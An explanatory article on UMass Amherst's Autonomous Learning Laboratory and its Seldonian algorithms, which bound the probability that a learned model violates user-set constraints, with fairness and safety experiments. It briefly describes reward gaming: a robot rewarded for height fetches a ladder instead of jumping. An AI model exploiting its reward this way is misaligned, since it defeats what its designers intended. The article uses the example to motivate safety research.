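# The Autonomous Learning Laboratory at UMass Amherst and its Seldonian algorithms for safe machine learning

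## The laboratory, its directors and its supporters

The Autonomous Learning Laboratory (ALL) is a research group in the Manning College of Information and Computer Sciences at the University of Massachusetts Amherst. Its founder, Andrew Barto, is one of the originators of reinforcement learning, the branch of artificial intelligence in which a program learns by trial and error which actions bring reward. The laboratory describes its focus as AI safety and reinforcement learning, "particularly the intersection of these two areas". Its best-known safety work is a family of learning algorithms that Philip S. Thomas, Bruno Castro da Silva, Barto and three co-authors introduced in the journal *Science* in November 2019. They called the algorithms Seldonian, after a character in Isaac Asimov's novels. The user of a Seldonian algorithm sets constraints on unwanted behavior and a limit on the probability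 that the algorithm will return a solution that breaks them.

On his university web page, *Andrew G. Barto*, Barto traces the need for safety work to the nature of reinforcement learning. It is a form of optimization, so a program can find ways of earning reward that nobody foresaw. Some are efficient new solutions, but sometimes the program learns to behave "in unsafe ways that the system's designers never even thought of". Scott Niekum, a former student of Barto's who now runs a robotics laboratory at Amherst, gave an example in a 2023 radio interview reprinted in UMass Amherst's *Pioneering AI Research to Address Complex Challenges in Society*. A designer who wants a robot to jump rewards it for every inch it gets off the ground, and the robot fetches a ladder and climbs it. Engineers and architects have used optimization for hundreds of years, and Barto thinks people can keep using it.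 He wants reinforcement learning researchers to adopt and extend the practices those professions use to keep their designs from doing harm.

### Learning as a search for the best score

A machine learning algorithm uses data to choose one solution from a large set of candidates. It looks for the candidate θ with the highest score f(θ) on some objective, such as how accurately it predicts. In supervised learning, the data include the right answers. In Thomas's example of handwriting recognition, people know which scrawls are an A and which are a B, so the algorithm can shift its decisions towards the correct label. Reinforcement learning is for problems where nobody can supply the right answer and the data show only how good the outcome was. One such problem, which Thomas's laboratory has studied, is how much insulin to inject to keep the blood glucose of a patient with type 1 diabetes near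 a target.

The solution in reinforcement learning is a policy, a rule that gives the probability of each action in each situation. In the diabetes case, the situation might include the current glucose reading and the size of the next meal, and the action is a dose. After each action the program receives a reward, a number that is high when glucose is close to the target and low when it is far off. The return is the total reward a policy collects in one run, such as one simulated day: G = R₁ + R₂ + … + Rₙ. Because chance affects every run, the usual objective is the expected return, the average of G over many runs.

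An average can hide rare disasters. In a hypothetical case, one policy has a return of 10 in 99 runs out of 100 and −100 in the other, for an average of 8.9, while a second policy returns 8 every time. An algorithm that maximizes expected return picks the first, but if the bad run is a patient in a coma, the user may well prefer the second.

As an example of the problems with supervised learning, Thomas points to a formula that courts in several American states used to predict whether defendants would reoffend. The news organization ProPublica found that it wrongly predicted reoffending almost twice as often for Black defendants as for white ones. The 2019 framework covers both kinds of learning. According to UMass Amherst, it was meant to shift responsibility for preventing such behavior from the people who use an algorithm to the researchers who design it.

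### From Adaptive NetWorks to ALL

Barto came to Amherst in 1977 as a postdoctoral researcher in a laboratory that worked on neural networks. He wanted to explore a theory that nerve cells behave like hedonists, each trying to maximize pleasure and minimize pain. Richard Sutton soon joined him as a doctoral student, and the two applied the idea to artificial learning systems. Psychologists had long studied trial and error in animals, but few people in computing considered it a promising way to build systems. Barto told the news site Axios in 2025 that their work had been "extremely unfashionable" at the start.

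UMass Amherst's *Autonomous Learning Laboratory* lists the group's earlier name as the Adaptive NetWorks (ANW) Laboratory, which recalls those beginnings. Barto calls the link between temporal-difference algorithms and the brain's dopamine system especially exciting. These algorithms learn from the difference between what they predicted and what then happened, and the dopamine system appears to signal a similar difference. The laboratory's long-term goals still include a better understanding of biological learning, along with safe and well-behaved AI.

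Sridhar Mahadevan also directed the laboratory. Barto's page lists him as a "Retired Co-Director", so he and Mahadevan probably shared the post for a time. Barto retired in 2012, but his students continued to finish their doctorates until 2015. The laboratory lists 44 former doctoral students, from Sutton in 1984 to James Kostas in 2025. Barto advised 28 of them, Mahadevan ten and Thomas six. Barto's students include Satinder Singh (1993), Doina Precup (2000) and George Konidaris (2011), who is now at Brown University. Michael Jordan was a postdoctoral researcher under Barto. According to UMass Amherst, more than a dozen of Barto's former students work in or lead reinforcement learning programs at universities around the world.

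In March 2025 Barto and Sutton received the 2024 Turing Award, the highest honor in computing, for developing the conceptual and algorithmic foundations of reinforcement learning. The award carries a $1 million prize. By then reinforcement learning was widely used outside the laboratory, including to refine chatbots' answers. Barto, who founded the laboratory, also contributed directly to its turn to safety by co-authoring the 2019 *Science* paper, seven years after he retired.

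### Who has directed it since 2017

Thomas completed his doctorate under Barto in 2015. He then worked as a postdoctoral researcher at Carnegie Mellon University with Emma Brunskill, who later co-authored the *Science* paper with him, and returned to Amherst as a faculty member. His UMass Amherst profile, *Philip Thomas*, as of September 2026, lists him as director of ALL from 2017 to 2026 and as a current faculty affiliate of the laboratory. He has testified before the artificial intelligence task force of the U.S. House of Representatives. He also co-founded the Reinforcement Learning Conference, which held its first meeting at Amherst in August 2024 with more than 500 participants.

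Da Silva, also a student of Barto's, completed his doctorate in 2014 and became an associate professor at the Federal University of Rio Grande do Sul in Brazil. He joined the Amherst faculty in 2021, according to UMass Amherst's *Bruno Castro da Silva*, and later became co-director with Thomas. Unlike Thomas, he starts from the problem of designing algorithms that break a complicated task into simpler ones and learn a reusable skill for each, so that a robot in a home doesn't have to learn everything from scratch. To be safe, these skills should also meet the user's requirements with high probability.

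It is unclear who directs the laboratory now. In July 2026 its website still listed da Silva and Thomas as co-directors, but the same page carried a recruiting notice for fall 2024, so nobody had thoroughly revised it for some time. Da Silva's personal page, *Bruno Castro da Silva*, still listed him as co-director in August 2026, but its list of publications stops in 2023. His university profile lists no directorship. Da Silva has most likely directed ALL alone since Thomas stepped down, but none of these pages confirms this, and the university may have made another arrangement.

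### Thomas's new laboratory

Thomas now directs the Computational Minds and Agent Well-Being (CMAW) Laboratory, also at Amherst. The lab studies two questions: how to describe mathematically the relation between computation, physical systems and an agent's experience, and how to design AI systems that do their jobs while also faring well themselves. Thomas calls the second "qualia optimization", where qualia are the felt qualities of experience, such as the hurt of a pain. In *Qualia Optimization*, a set of slides from 2026, Thomas assumes that AI agents are conscious and that their experience needs improving, and asks what would follow. Thomas also assumes that if a process in a program works like the biological process behind a human experience, the program has a similar experience. The task is then to choose a learning algorithm, and an interface that controls which perceptions and rewards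 reach the agent, so that both 𝔭, which measures performance, and 𝔮, which measures the quality of the agent's experience, are high.

𝔮 is very hard to define. If it is the total reward that the agent receives, a designer can raise it by adding a positive constant to every reward and having the algorithm subtract that constant wherever it uses the reward. The agent still learns and acts exactly as before. Thomas compares this to changing the convention for reading binary numbers, under which the same eight bits can stand for 164, −36 or 37. Such a convention should not determine how a system feels, so he looks for a 𝔮 that stays the same under any reversible re-encoding of what the agent perceives, remembers and does. Total reward fails this test, and so does the total of the prediction errors that resemble dopamine signals. A measure of how strongly the agent's behavior is reinforced does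 better, at least for algorithms that adjust a policy directly, because it uses ratios of probabilities that re-encoding does not change. But Thomas has no general definition of reinforcement, and he does not find a formula that satisfies him.

Qualia optimization differs from the Seldonian work in that it concerns the welfare of the program, whereas a Seldonian algorithm protects people from what a program does. The user of a Seldonian algorithm can state the limit and check it against data, but no data yet exist that could show whether a proposed 𝔮 measures anything the program feels. This work began before Thomas left the directorship. The technical report on qualia optimization has a 2025 number, and an undergraduate, Derek Lacy, wrote an honors thesis on reinforcement bias in the fall of 2024. Thomas still works on safety and on off-policy evaluation, which estimates how a new policy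 would perform from data gathered under a different one.

### Funders and the collaboration with BERI

UMass Amherst's profile of Thomas lists the funders of his research as the National Science Foundation, the U.S. Army, DARPA (the Pentagon's research agency), Insulet, Adobe Research, Dolby, Meta, Google and Raytheon. Insulet makes insulin pumps, which probably explains its interest in a group that studies insulin dosing. The list covers all of Thomas's research and gives no amounts or years, so it doesn't show which funders supported the Seldonian work.

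The laboratory has had a different kind of help from the Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative (BERI), a charity that supports university groups whose work might reduce existential risk, the danger of human extinction or a comparable permanent catastrophe. Andrew Critch founded BERI in 2017, according to *Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative*, an entry on the EA Forum, the effective altruism movement's discussion site. By July 2022 its largest donor was Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype, who had given it more than $7 million for its own work and its collaborations.

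BERI usually provides administrative help. In a call for applicants in July 2023, it offered to buy equipment, software and food, give researchers an Uber account for travel, and hire experts for research support, which can be difficult or impossible through a university's own channels. It said it had provided more than $6 million in support across all its partners since 2017. ALL first worked with BERI on a trial basis, and by December 2021 it had become one of the charity's five main collaborations. The other four were the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford, the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk at Cambridge, the Center for Human-Compatible AI at Berkeley and the Stanford Existential Risks Initiative. Existential risk was a central concern for those four groups, whereas ALL was a reinforcement learning laboratory whose published safety work dealt with matters such as medical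 treatment and fair lending.

The Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF-2022-H2 S-Process Recommendations* (2022) lists $150,000 from Tallinn for the "BERI-ALL Collaboration", with BERI rather than the university as the receiving charity. It lists a similar amount, $168,000, for BERI's work with the Berkeley center. According to the document, some of its grants might not happen, so the entry is good evidence that Tallinn meant to give the money but weaker evidence that BERI received it.

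In January 2022 BERI surveyed people at its 14 university collaborations. Respondents reported that 35% of the projects BERI had helped would not have happened without it, and that another 54% would have gone more slowly or taken more of their own time. The survey was anonymous, but everyone asked belonged to a group that got BERI's services for free, and only 28 of 58 people answered, so the figures probably overstate how much the help mattered. They also don't show results for Amherst separately.

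By January 2024 BERI was working with 37 university groups. It is unclear whether ALL was still one of them. The 2022 recommendation is the latest dated evidence of the collaboration, and no end date or renewal has been found.

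## How a Seldonian algorithm works

*Preventing undesirable behavior of intelligent machines*, a 2019 *Science* paper by Thomas, Castro da Silva and colleagues, starts from the difficulty of forbidding a behavior when using a learning algorithm. The user usually has to do it through the score f(θ), commonly by subtracting a penalty and maximizing f(θ) − λh(θ), where h measures the unwanted behavior and λ is a weight the user picks. If λ is too small, the penalty makes no difference, and if it is too large, the algorithm loses accuracy unnecessarily. The user can't tell from the value of λ what behavior it will produce.

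The paper's example is a program that predicts job applicants' aptitude from a score for their résumés, using invented data. Two groups of equal size, A and B, have average aptitudes of 1 and −1, and each applicant's résumé score is their aptitude plus random noise. The most accurate prediction is then two-thirds of the résumé score, which pulls predictions towards zero. The program therefore underrates group A by a third of a point on average and overrates group B by the same amount. It does so without any information about who belongs to which group, and the gap of 0.67 between the groups' average errors would remain even with an infinite number of applicants.

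The user needs a λ of about 4.9 to bring the average gap below 0.1. Thomas and colleagues found this value by trying a range of weights over 1,000 trials, each with a new data set, but a real user has only one data set. Even with this λ, the limit holds only on average, because a small data set can show no gap by chance and still lead to a program with a large gap. A limit on the gap is easier to choose than λ because it is in the same units as the predictions.

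Other methods require knowledge that users rarely have. To list the permitted solutions in advance, a user would have to know which settings of a large neural network would make a robot hurt someone, and nobody knows that. Most methods that directly limit the probability of harm require the user to know the distribution that the data come from.

### Hari Seldon and the designer's job

Seldonian algorithms are named after Hari Seldon, a character in Asimov's Foundation series. In UMass Amherst's *New Machine Learning Algorithms Offer Safety and Fairness Guarantees*, Thomas explains that the galactic empire in these novels is collapsing, partly because the Three Laws of Robotics require certainty. No robot can be certain that an action will never harm a human, so the robots are paralyzed with indecision. Seldon proposes reasoning about safety in terms of probability.

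Responsibility shifts from users to designers because many users are experts in medicine or business, not in statistics. UMass Amherst's *AI Safety* argues that when a system misbehaves, researchers should ask how a better design would have let the user prevent it, rather than what the user did wrong. The designer has to supply an algorithm that respects the limits the user sets and an interface for setting them. In some versions, the user types an equation that, for example, caps the difference between the error rates for men and women. In others, the user labels past outcomes as harmful or harmless, without needing to know what caused them. The user still has to decide what counts as harm and how much of it to tolerate.

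### The formal problem

The designer's task is to choose a learning algorithm a that maximizes f(a), subject to

Pr(gᵢ(a(D)) ≤ 0) ≥ 1 − δᵢ for every i from 1 to n.

The symbols have these meanings:

- D is the data set that the algorithm receives, together with any random numbers it uses.
- a(D) is the solution θ that algorithm a returns when it runs on D.
- f(a) is the usefulness of the algorithm, for example the average accuracy of the solutions it returns. It scores a whole algorithm, whereas f(θ) scored a single solution.
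- gᵢ is the i-th measure of unwanted behavior. A solution is acceptable when gᵢ(θ) is at most zero and unacceptable when it is above zero.
- δᵢ is the permitted probability of failure for that measure.
- n is the number of behavioral constraints.

Pr stands for probability, and D is the only random part of the formula. A given solution is either acceptable or not, even if nobody knows which. Suppose that 1,000 teams each collect their own data from the same population and run the same algorithm with δ = 0.05. The guarantee is that, on average, no more than 50 of them will get an unacceptable solution. A team can't use the guarantee to find out whether it is one of them.

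The algorithm returns No Solution Found (NSF) when the data don't support any solution. This counts as acceptable because g(NSF) is set to zero. δ therefore limits the share of all runs that return an unacceptable solution, and the share of returned solutions that are unacceptable can be much higher. If 900 of the 1,000 teams got NSF, 50 of the other 100 could have unacceptable solutions without violating the guarantee.

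Each constraint has its own δ. With two constraints at 5% each, the chance that the solution breaks at least one of them can be as high as 10%. A user who wants to limit this overall chance can combine the constraints into one or choose smaller values of δ.

Finding the algorithm with the highest f(a) is generally intractable. Thomas and colleagues therefore call an algorithm Seldonian if it satisfies all the constraints and is designed to achieve a high f(a).

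### Candidate selection and the safety test

UMass Amherst's *A Simple Seldonian Algorithm* describes the usual design, which it says people often mistake for the only one. The algorithm first splits the data into D₁, for choosing a candidate solution, and D₂, for testing it. The résumé example put 20% of the data into D₁. The code in UMass Amherst's *Safety Test* puts in 40%, which the university calls arbitrary. A larger D₁ gives a better candidate but leaves less data for testing it.

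The next step, candidate selection, searches for the solution that scores best on D₁ among those likely to pass the safety test. To predict the result of the test, the algorithm works out the upper bound on g that the test would compute if D₂ resembled D₁:

predicted bound = m₁ + 2t·s₁/√n₂.

Here m₁ and s₁ are the mean and standard deviation of the measured values of g in D₁, n₂ is the number of cases in D₂, and t is a multiplier from Student's t-distribution that grows as δ gets smaller. The safety test uses the same formula without the 2. The search tends to pick solutions that happen to look good on D₁, so the prediction is often too optimistic when the constraint conflicts with the objective. The designers doubled the margin to compensate, and they call this a "hack".

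The code in UMass Amherst's *Candidate Selection* gives any solution that is likely to fail the safety test a score of −100,000 minus the amount by which its predicted bound exceeds zero. This keeps the search from choosing these solutions and steers it towards ones that are likely to pass.

The safety test then uses only D₂ to compute m₂ + t·s₂/√n₂, a high-confidence upper bound on g for this candidate. If the bound is at most zero for every constraint, the algorithm returns the candidate. Otherwise it returns NSF.

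The guarantee depends on keeping D₂ out of the search. If 1,000 unacceptable solutions each had a 5% chance of passing a test on the same data, about 50 would pass by luck, and an algorithm that searched for the best-scoring solution among those that passed would return one of them. In general, Thomas and colleagues show that the risk of a bad result can reach δ times the number of possible solutions, up to 100%. With held-out data, the algorithm tests only one candidate, so the chance of a false pass stays at 5%.

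For the same reason, the candidate can come from anywhere, as long as D₂ played no part in producing it. A user could put somebody else's model through the safety test alone, but the test would offer no way to repair the model if it failed. *Conformal Policy Control* (2026), which proposes a different method of limiting risk, objects that a Seldonian algorithm "cannot regulate an existing solution trained by some third-party algorithm". This is true of candidate selection, which has to run the search itself.

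### An example with numbers

Suppose a hospital wants a program to predict how long patients will stay, and counts a prediction as harmful if it is more than two days too short. Harm is then a yes/no event that the hospital can check for every past patient. The hospital accepts a harm rate of at most 10%, so g(θ) = Pr(harm) − 0.10. It sets δ = 0.05, so the algorithm may have at most a 5% chance of returning a program that harms more than 10% of patients.

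The candidate harms 6% of the held-out patients. Hoeffding's inequality, a theorem about averages of independent values that lie in a fixed range, gives this upper bound on the true rate:

observed rate + √(ln(1/δ)/(2n)).

With n = 1,000 held-out patients, the second term is 3.9 percentage points and the bound is about 9.9%, so the candidate passes. With 500 patients, the term is 5.5 points and the bound is about 11.5%, so the algorithm returns NSF even though the observed rate is the same. Halving the term requires four times as many patients. With fewer than 150 patients, a candidate would fail even if it harmed none of them.

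Hoeffding's inequality needs so much data because it holds for every possible distribution within the range, including the most widely spread. Student's t-test instead uses the spread measured in the data. For a 6% harm rate the standard deviation is about 0.24, and with 500 patients the bound is 0.06 + 1.65 × 0.24/√500, or about 7.8%. The candidate that failed under Hoeffding's inequality now passes, but the guarantee is only approximate, because the t-test assumes that the average of the measurements follows a bell curve. An algorithm that relies on such an assumption is called quasi-Seldonian.

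The approximation is riskier with small samples. If 6 of 100 held-out patients came to harm, the t-test bound would be just under 10% and the candidate would pass. An exact calculation for yes/no events gives a bound of about 11.5%, so the candidate would fail. With 500 patients and the same rate of harm, the exact bound is about 8%, and the candidate passes under both methods. Thomas and colleagues defend the t-test by arguing that even high-risk medical research relies on it. They ask designers to state the assumptions behind a quasi-Seldonian algorithm clearly, since users may not know them.

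The t-test can require far less data than Hoeffding's inequality. Thomas and colleagues ran both versions of the algorithm on the résumé problem, with a maximum gap of 0.1 and δ = 0.05. The Hoeffding version needed around 300,000 applicants before it returned a solution more often than not, while the t-test version needed around 10,000. The Hoeffding version never returned a solution with too large a gap, and the t-test version returned one in fewer than 5% of trials, which is within the limit set by δ.

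However, more data don't always lead to a solution. UMass Amherst's *Plotting* describes a simulation in which a quasi-Seldonian algorithm had to keep a program's average squared error between 1.25 and 2.0, with δ = 0.1 for each limit. The algorithm ran 1,000 times at each data size, up to 65,536 cases. It broke a constraint in at most 0.5% of runs, but its chance of returning a solution leveled off at around 80%.

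The design probably explains this. The objective favors a low error, which moves the candidate towards the lower limit of 1.25. Candidate selection leaves a margin above that limit, but the margin shrinks with more data at the same rate as the chance differences between D₁ and D₂. If D₁ holds 40% of the data, a candidate at this margin has about a 79% chance of passing, however large the data set. The researchers proved that a similar algorithm will almost always return a solution, given enough data, if one exists that meets every constraint with some margin. They left open whether this algorithm will too, and the plateau suggests that it won't.

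### How the guarantee is lost

The guarantee covers a single run and assumes that the data come from the population in which the solution will be used. Suppose the hospital's program harms 4% of younger patients and 12% of older ones. If a quarter of the patients are older, the overall rate is 6%. At another hospital, where nine in ten are older, the same program harms 11.2%, and a safety test on the first hospital's data could not have revealed this. The Seldonian Toolkit's *Overview* gives the example of a model that is fair in Los Angeles but perhaps not in New York. UMass Amherst's *Seldonian Machine Learning Toolkit* lists some later methods that deal with such changes, but the software's own guarantees assume that nothing has changed. They also assume that no one has tampered with the data, since altering even a few records can make the result extremely unsafe.

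Users can also lose the guarantee by adjusting a setting after an NSF and rerunning the algorithm until something passes. If a user tests 20 unacceptable candidates on separate data, and each has a 5% chance of passing, the chance that at least one passes is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or 64%. If the tests share data, the only general upper limit on that chance is the number of runs times δ, which is 100% here.

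According to UMass Amherst's *Advanced Topics*, a user who gets NSF must use entirely new data for the next safety test. This stops the old results from influencing the new test, but the risk still adds up and can reach 64% over 20 attempts with δ at 0.05. The user could keep the total risk at 5% by setting δ to 0.0025 for each attempt. In the hospital example, Hoeffding's bound with 1,000 patients would then rise from 9.9% to 11.5%, and the candidate would fail the safety test. The hospital would need 2,000 patients for each attempt to get back to 9.9%. UMass Amherst lists how to reuse data safely as an open problem.

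### What to do with No Solution Found

An algorithm that always returned NSF would satisfy every constraint but be worthless, because a hospital can't act on NSF. Thomas and colleagues accept that such an algorithm is Seldonian, but a sensible f gives it a very low score, so designers have a reason to look for one that returns NSF less often.

A Seldonian algorithm must be able to return NSF ("No Solution Found") because users can ask for the impossible. In the résumé example, a user might demand that groups A and B have almost equal average predictions and almost equal average errors. The groups differ in average aptitude, so no program can do both. A user might also demand high confidence from a few dozen cases. An algorithm that always returned a solution would sometimes break its guarantee.

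Thomas and colleagues' main reply to the objection is that NSF usually does no harm when users already have a way of making the decision and want the algorithm to improve on it. They made this argument in *Science* in 2019 and in an earlier version of the framework, *On Ensuring that Intelligent Machines Are Well-Behaved* (2017). After an NSF, the hospital keeps its current method and can gather more data for another attempt. For users who can't wait, they suggest a weaker standard, under which the algorithm may return a solution unless the available data could be used to show with high confidence that it is unacceptable. They don't find this guarantee satisfying, however.

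NSF works best when the constraint compares the new solution with the old one, as in the insulin experiment, where the new policy must not make low blood sugar more common. Keeping the old policy then meets the constraint by definition. When the constraint is a fixed limit such as 10%, the old policy may exceed it. If the hospital's current method harms 15% of patients, NSF leaves that method in place, and the formula still counts the run as acceptable. The algorithm also gives no reason for an NSF, so the hospital can't tell whether data from more patients would help or whether its requirements conflict. According to the Seldonian Toolkit documentation, Seldonian algorithms may not be appropriate where there is no existing system to keep.

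## Fair prediction: the student-grade experiment and what followed

Thomas and colleagues tested the method on the records of 43,303 university students in Brazil. Each record contained the student's gender, scores on nine entrance exams, and grade point average (GPA) over the first three semesters, on a scale from 0 to 4. The task was to predict GPA from the exam scores alone. A university could use such a program to filter applications, much as companies filter résumés.

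They began with three standard methods: linear regression, a neural network with ten hidden units, and a random forest, which averages the predictions of many decision trees. They trained each method on all the students but one, predicted that student's GPA, and repeated this for every student. On average, all three methods predicted grades too low for women and too high for men, and the average errors differed by almost 0.3 grade points. Most GPAs lie near the top of the scale, so this difference could put an applicant behind many others.

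The behavioral constraint required the average errors for women and men to differ by at most 0.05, with δ = 0.05. The researchers used a quasi-Seldonian form of linear regression, with a t-test as its safety test. They also tried adding a penalty on the gap, with weight λ, to both ordinary and quasi-Seldonian regression.

| Method | Average error for women minus average error for men |
|---|---|
| Linear regression | −0.28 |
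| Neural network | −0.27 |
| Random forest | −0.27 |
| Linear regression with penalty, λ = 0.1 | −0.26 |
| Linear regression with penalty, λ = 1 | −0.04 |
| Quasi-Seldonian regression | 0.03 |
| Quasi-Seldonian with penalty, λ = 0.1 | 0.03 |
| Quasi-Seldonian with penalty, λ = 1 | 0.01 |

None of these programs uses a student's gender to make a prediction. Quasi-Seldonian regression can close the gap only by reweighting the nine exams so that the ones women did relatively well on count more. This made its predictions slightly less accurate overall.

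A penalty with λ = 1 did nearly as well on these data, but a user who picked 0.1 would have removed almost none of the gap. The quasi-Seldonian versions met the limit with either weight and never returned NSF. However, the 43,303 training sets were almost identical, since each left out only one student. The experiment therefore provides little evidence about how often the algorithm would fail on fresh data, the rate that δ limits.

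### Five definitions of fairness

A second experiment did vary the data. The program now had to predict whether a student's GPA would be at least 3.0, and the researchers tested five definitions of fairness from the literature, each with its own tolerance:

- Disparate impact: the share of one gender that the program predicts will reach 3.0 must be at least 80% of the share of the other.
- Demographic parity: those two shares may differ by at most 15 percentage points.
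- Equal opportunity: the false negative rates may differ by at most 20 points. A false negative is a student who reaches 3.0 although the program predicted otherwise.
- Predictive equality: the false positive rates may differ by at most 20 points.
- Equalized odds: this combines the previous two, with a tolerance of 0.35.

The researchers ran 250 trials at each data size, training on a random sample of students and checking the result on a larger sample of other students. The Seldonian and quasi-Seldonian algorithms violated the fairness constraint in fewer than 5% of trials for every definition of fairness and every data size. Standard methods usually violated it regardless of how much data they had. Fairlearn and Fairness Constraints, two leading methods for fair classification at the time, each produced unfair programs under at least one definition.

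The comparison is partly uneven because Fairness Constraints was designed only for disparate impact, and the available Fairlearn code covered only demographic parity and equalized odds. The researchers used Fairlearn's equalized odds constraint as a stand-in for the other three definitions. A more telling result is that both methods often failed on definitions they were designed for when the training set was small. Both always return a program, unlike a Seldonian algorithm, which can return NSF.

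With little data, the Seldonian algorithms sometimes returned few solutions or less accurate ones. With enough data, they were nearly as accurate as the best alternatives, which were often unfair. The fairness limits were also loose. The limit for demographic parity allowed the program to predict success for 60% of men and 45% of women. Thomas and colleagues chose the limits for illustration, and stricter ones would have required more data or reduced accuracy further.

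### Writing a constraint

UMass Amherst gives this example of a constraint that a user of the classification algorithm can type, where FN is the false negative rate:

|FN[male] − FN[female]| ≤ 0.1

The user can also require the ratio of the two rates to stay below 1.1, whichever rate is the numerator. The algorithm can estimate each rate from held-out data without bias, but not their ratio. It therefore computes an interval for each rate and finds the largest ratio possible if both rates lie within their intervals.

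Suppose the interval is 12% to 18% for men and 15% to 23% for women. The difference could then be anywhere from −11 points (12 − 23) to 3 points (18 − 15). The gap could be as large as 11 points, so the algorithm returns NSF. All four endpoints must be right at once, so with δ = 0.05 each could have a 1.25% chance of being wrong.

This works for a wide range of formulas, but it needs more data than a direct bound. Because the two rates come from different people, both estimates are unlikely to be off by the maximum in opposite directions. A direct interval for the difference would extend about √(3² + 4²) = 5 points either side of −4. The largest difference in that interval would be 9 points, so the program would pass. The first experiment on student grades used a direct bound of this kind. It paired women with men and bounded the average difference between their errors.

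In 2023, Austin Hoag, James Kostas, da Silva, Thomas and Yuriy Brun published the Seldonian Toolkit, a set of Python programs for applying these methods. According to UMass Amherst, its Engine library runs a Seldonian algorithm on the user's data, and its Experiments library measures how well the algorithm performs and how much data it needs. Beginners can build a constraint in a graphical interface. The toolkit can't train random forests or support vector machines, but users can compare their results with those of such models.

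It is unclear whether anyone still maintains the toolkit. The University of Massachusetts says Thomas started it and still supervises it, but the statement is undated. The toolkit's home page lists no company, court or school that has used it.

### Loans, recidivism and tutoring

The grade data contain the right answer for every student, but a bank learns whether an applicant repays only if it makes the loan. *Offline Contextual Bandits with High Probability Fairness Guarantees* (Metevier, Giguere and colleagues, 2019) extended the framework to problems of this kind, called contextual bandit problems. In these, a program receives a description of a person, chooses one action and observes only the result of that action.

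Their algorithm, RobinHood, works without right answers. It uses importance sampling to judge a new policy from old decisions, weighting each past outcome by how much more or less likely the new policy would have been to take the same action. If the old policy approved a certain kind of applicant with probability 0.5 and the new one would with probability 0.8, each approved loan to that kind of applicant counts 0.8/0.5 = 1.6 times. The user has to know the old probabilities, and the old policy must have given some chance to every action the new one might take. A bank that never lent to some group can't use its records to work out what would happen if it did.

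Metevier and colleagues tested RobinHood on German credit records, ProPublica's recidivism data and a tutoring system. For the tutoring system, they ran a user study and tried several of their own definitions of fairness. RobinHood found fair policies in all three settings and performed about as well as other bandit algorithms. *Group-Sensitive Offline Contextual Bandits* (2025) argues that RobinHood is hard to apply to large data sets with many features because it relies on black-box optimization, which tries out solutions without using the mathematical form of the problem. Thomas and colleagues had already noted that the amount of computation this search requires could be a concern for large data sets.

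### Who decides what is fair

An anonymous reviewer for NeurIPS, the conference that accepted the bandit paper, objected to the word "fair". The reviewer thought the paper's real contribution was making sure that a model has certain statistical properties, and that fairness metrics were only one example.

The same objection applies to the grade experiment, where the guarantee could hold for the wrong quantity. The constraint limits only the average errors, so a program could underrate the best women and overrate the weakest and still pass if the errors canceled out. GPA may also be a poor measure of what a university ought to value.

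Definitions of fairness can also conflict. Suppose 50% of women and 30% of men reach a GPA of 3.0, and a program has the same error rates for both: it correctly identifies 80% of those who will reach 3.0 and wrongly predicts success for 20% of those who won't. It then predicts success for 50% of women and 38% of men. The gap of 12 points is (0.8 − 0.2) × (0.5 − 0.3). If the error rates stay equal across the two groups, the gap disappears only when the 80% and the 20% become the same number, which makes the predictions no better than chance. A looser limit, such as the 15 points in the experiment, allows the 12-point gap, so the conflict doesn't show. Under a strict limit, a Seldonian algorithm has to return either a nearly useless program or NSF.

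Thomas and colleagues reply that the right definition depends on the application, so the user should choose it. Sometimes the law influences that choice. US employment regulators, for example, use the 80% rule for hiring. Leaving the choice to the user is reasonable for the designer of a tool, and it has the advantage that a regulator or a court can read the formula. But the user is the bank or the university, not the applicant, and it can choose a definition that requires little change from it. Weber, Metevier and colleagues (2022), in *Enforcing Delayed-Impact Fairness Guarantees*, acknowledge that an adversary could use their method to enforce bias. *Just AI Governance and the Forbidden-Boundary Principle* (2026) warns that fairness measures in general focus on what is measurable, and calls algorithmic fairness necessary but not sufficient for just AI.

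### Effects that appear later

The definitions above compare predictions with one another or with the right answers, so a loan that looks fair by any of them can still leave the borrower worse off two years later. Weber and colleagues' algorithm, ELF (Enforcing Long-term Fairness), lets the user constrain the later outcome. The measure is g(θ) = τ − E[I], where I is the later outcome, such as the savings rate, E[I] is its average for people in a given group, and τ is the lowest average the user will accept.

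Earlier methods for this problem needed a mathematical model of how predictions affect people's lives. ELF needs only records of what happened to people after an existing program made predictions about them. It uses importance sampling to estimate what would have happened under a new program. As with RobinHood, the old program must have had some chance of making every prediction the new one might make.

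The experiment used records of young people in foster care in the United States. The program had to predict who would have a full-time job after leaving care. The average later outcome had to be at least as good as under the old program for Black people and for white people, with δ = 0.1 for each constraint. In 500 trials at each data size, ELF never returned a program that broke either constraint. It returned a solution 91% of the time with 4,096 cases. With 1,000 cases its accuracy was 83%, compared with more than 90% for the other methods, but the difference shrank with more data. Fairlearn, Fairness Constraints and a quasi-Seldonian algorithm with conventional definitions of fairness always broke at least one of the two constraints.

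The last result supports the reviewer's objection, since a guarantee for one definition of fairness gave no protection on another measure. But the researchers had invented the later outcome. In the main experiment it was 0.9 times the prediction (1 for a job, 0 for none) plus a random amount that the program couldn't affect. The constraints therefore required little more than predicting a job at least as often as the old program did for each race, and the other methods had no information about this. The experiment shows that the statistics work, but not that ELF's predictions would improve people's lives.

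ELF also relies more heavily than the original method on the assumption that the world stays the same. To learn how a loan affects savings after two years, a bank has to wait two years, and by then its customers and the economy may have changed. Weber and colleagues accept that this may make the assumption unreasonable.

### When the mix of people changes

In 2022 Stephen Giguere and colleagues at the laboratory published Shifty, a family of algorithms for one such change, a shift in the proportions of groups. The user either gives the new proportions or, if they are unknown, sets a range for each. In the earlier hospital example, if the user had allowed for up to 90% older patients, the safety test would have had to account for a harm rate of 11.2%. That is above the 10% limit, so the program would almost certainly have failed the test.

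In exchange, the user has to name the characteristic that may shift and choose the range well, and the people within each group must stay the same in every other respect. *Fairness Under Group-Conditional Prior Probability Shift* (2026) studies a case that the last condition rules out, in which a disease becomes more common in one group but not in another. If the program still detects 80% of the sick and wrongly flags 10% of the healthy, its error rates are the same as before, so definitions of fairness based on those rates are unaffected. But if the disease spreads from 10% to 30% of a group, the program flags 31% of that group instead of 17%, so it may no longer meet a limit on demographic parity that it met before.

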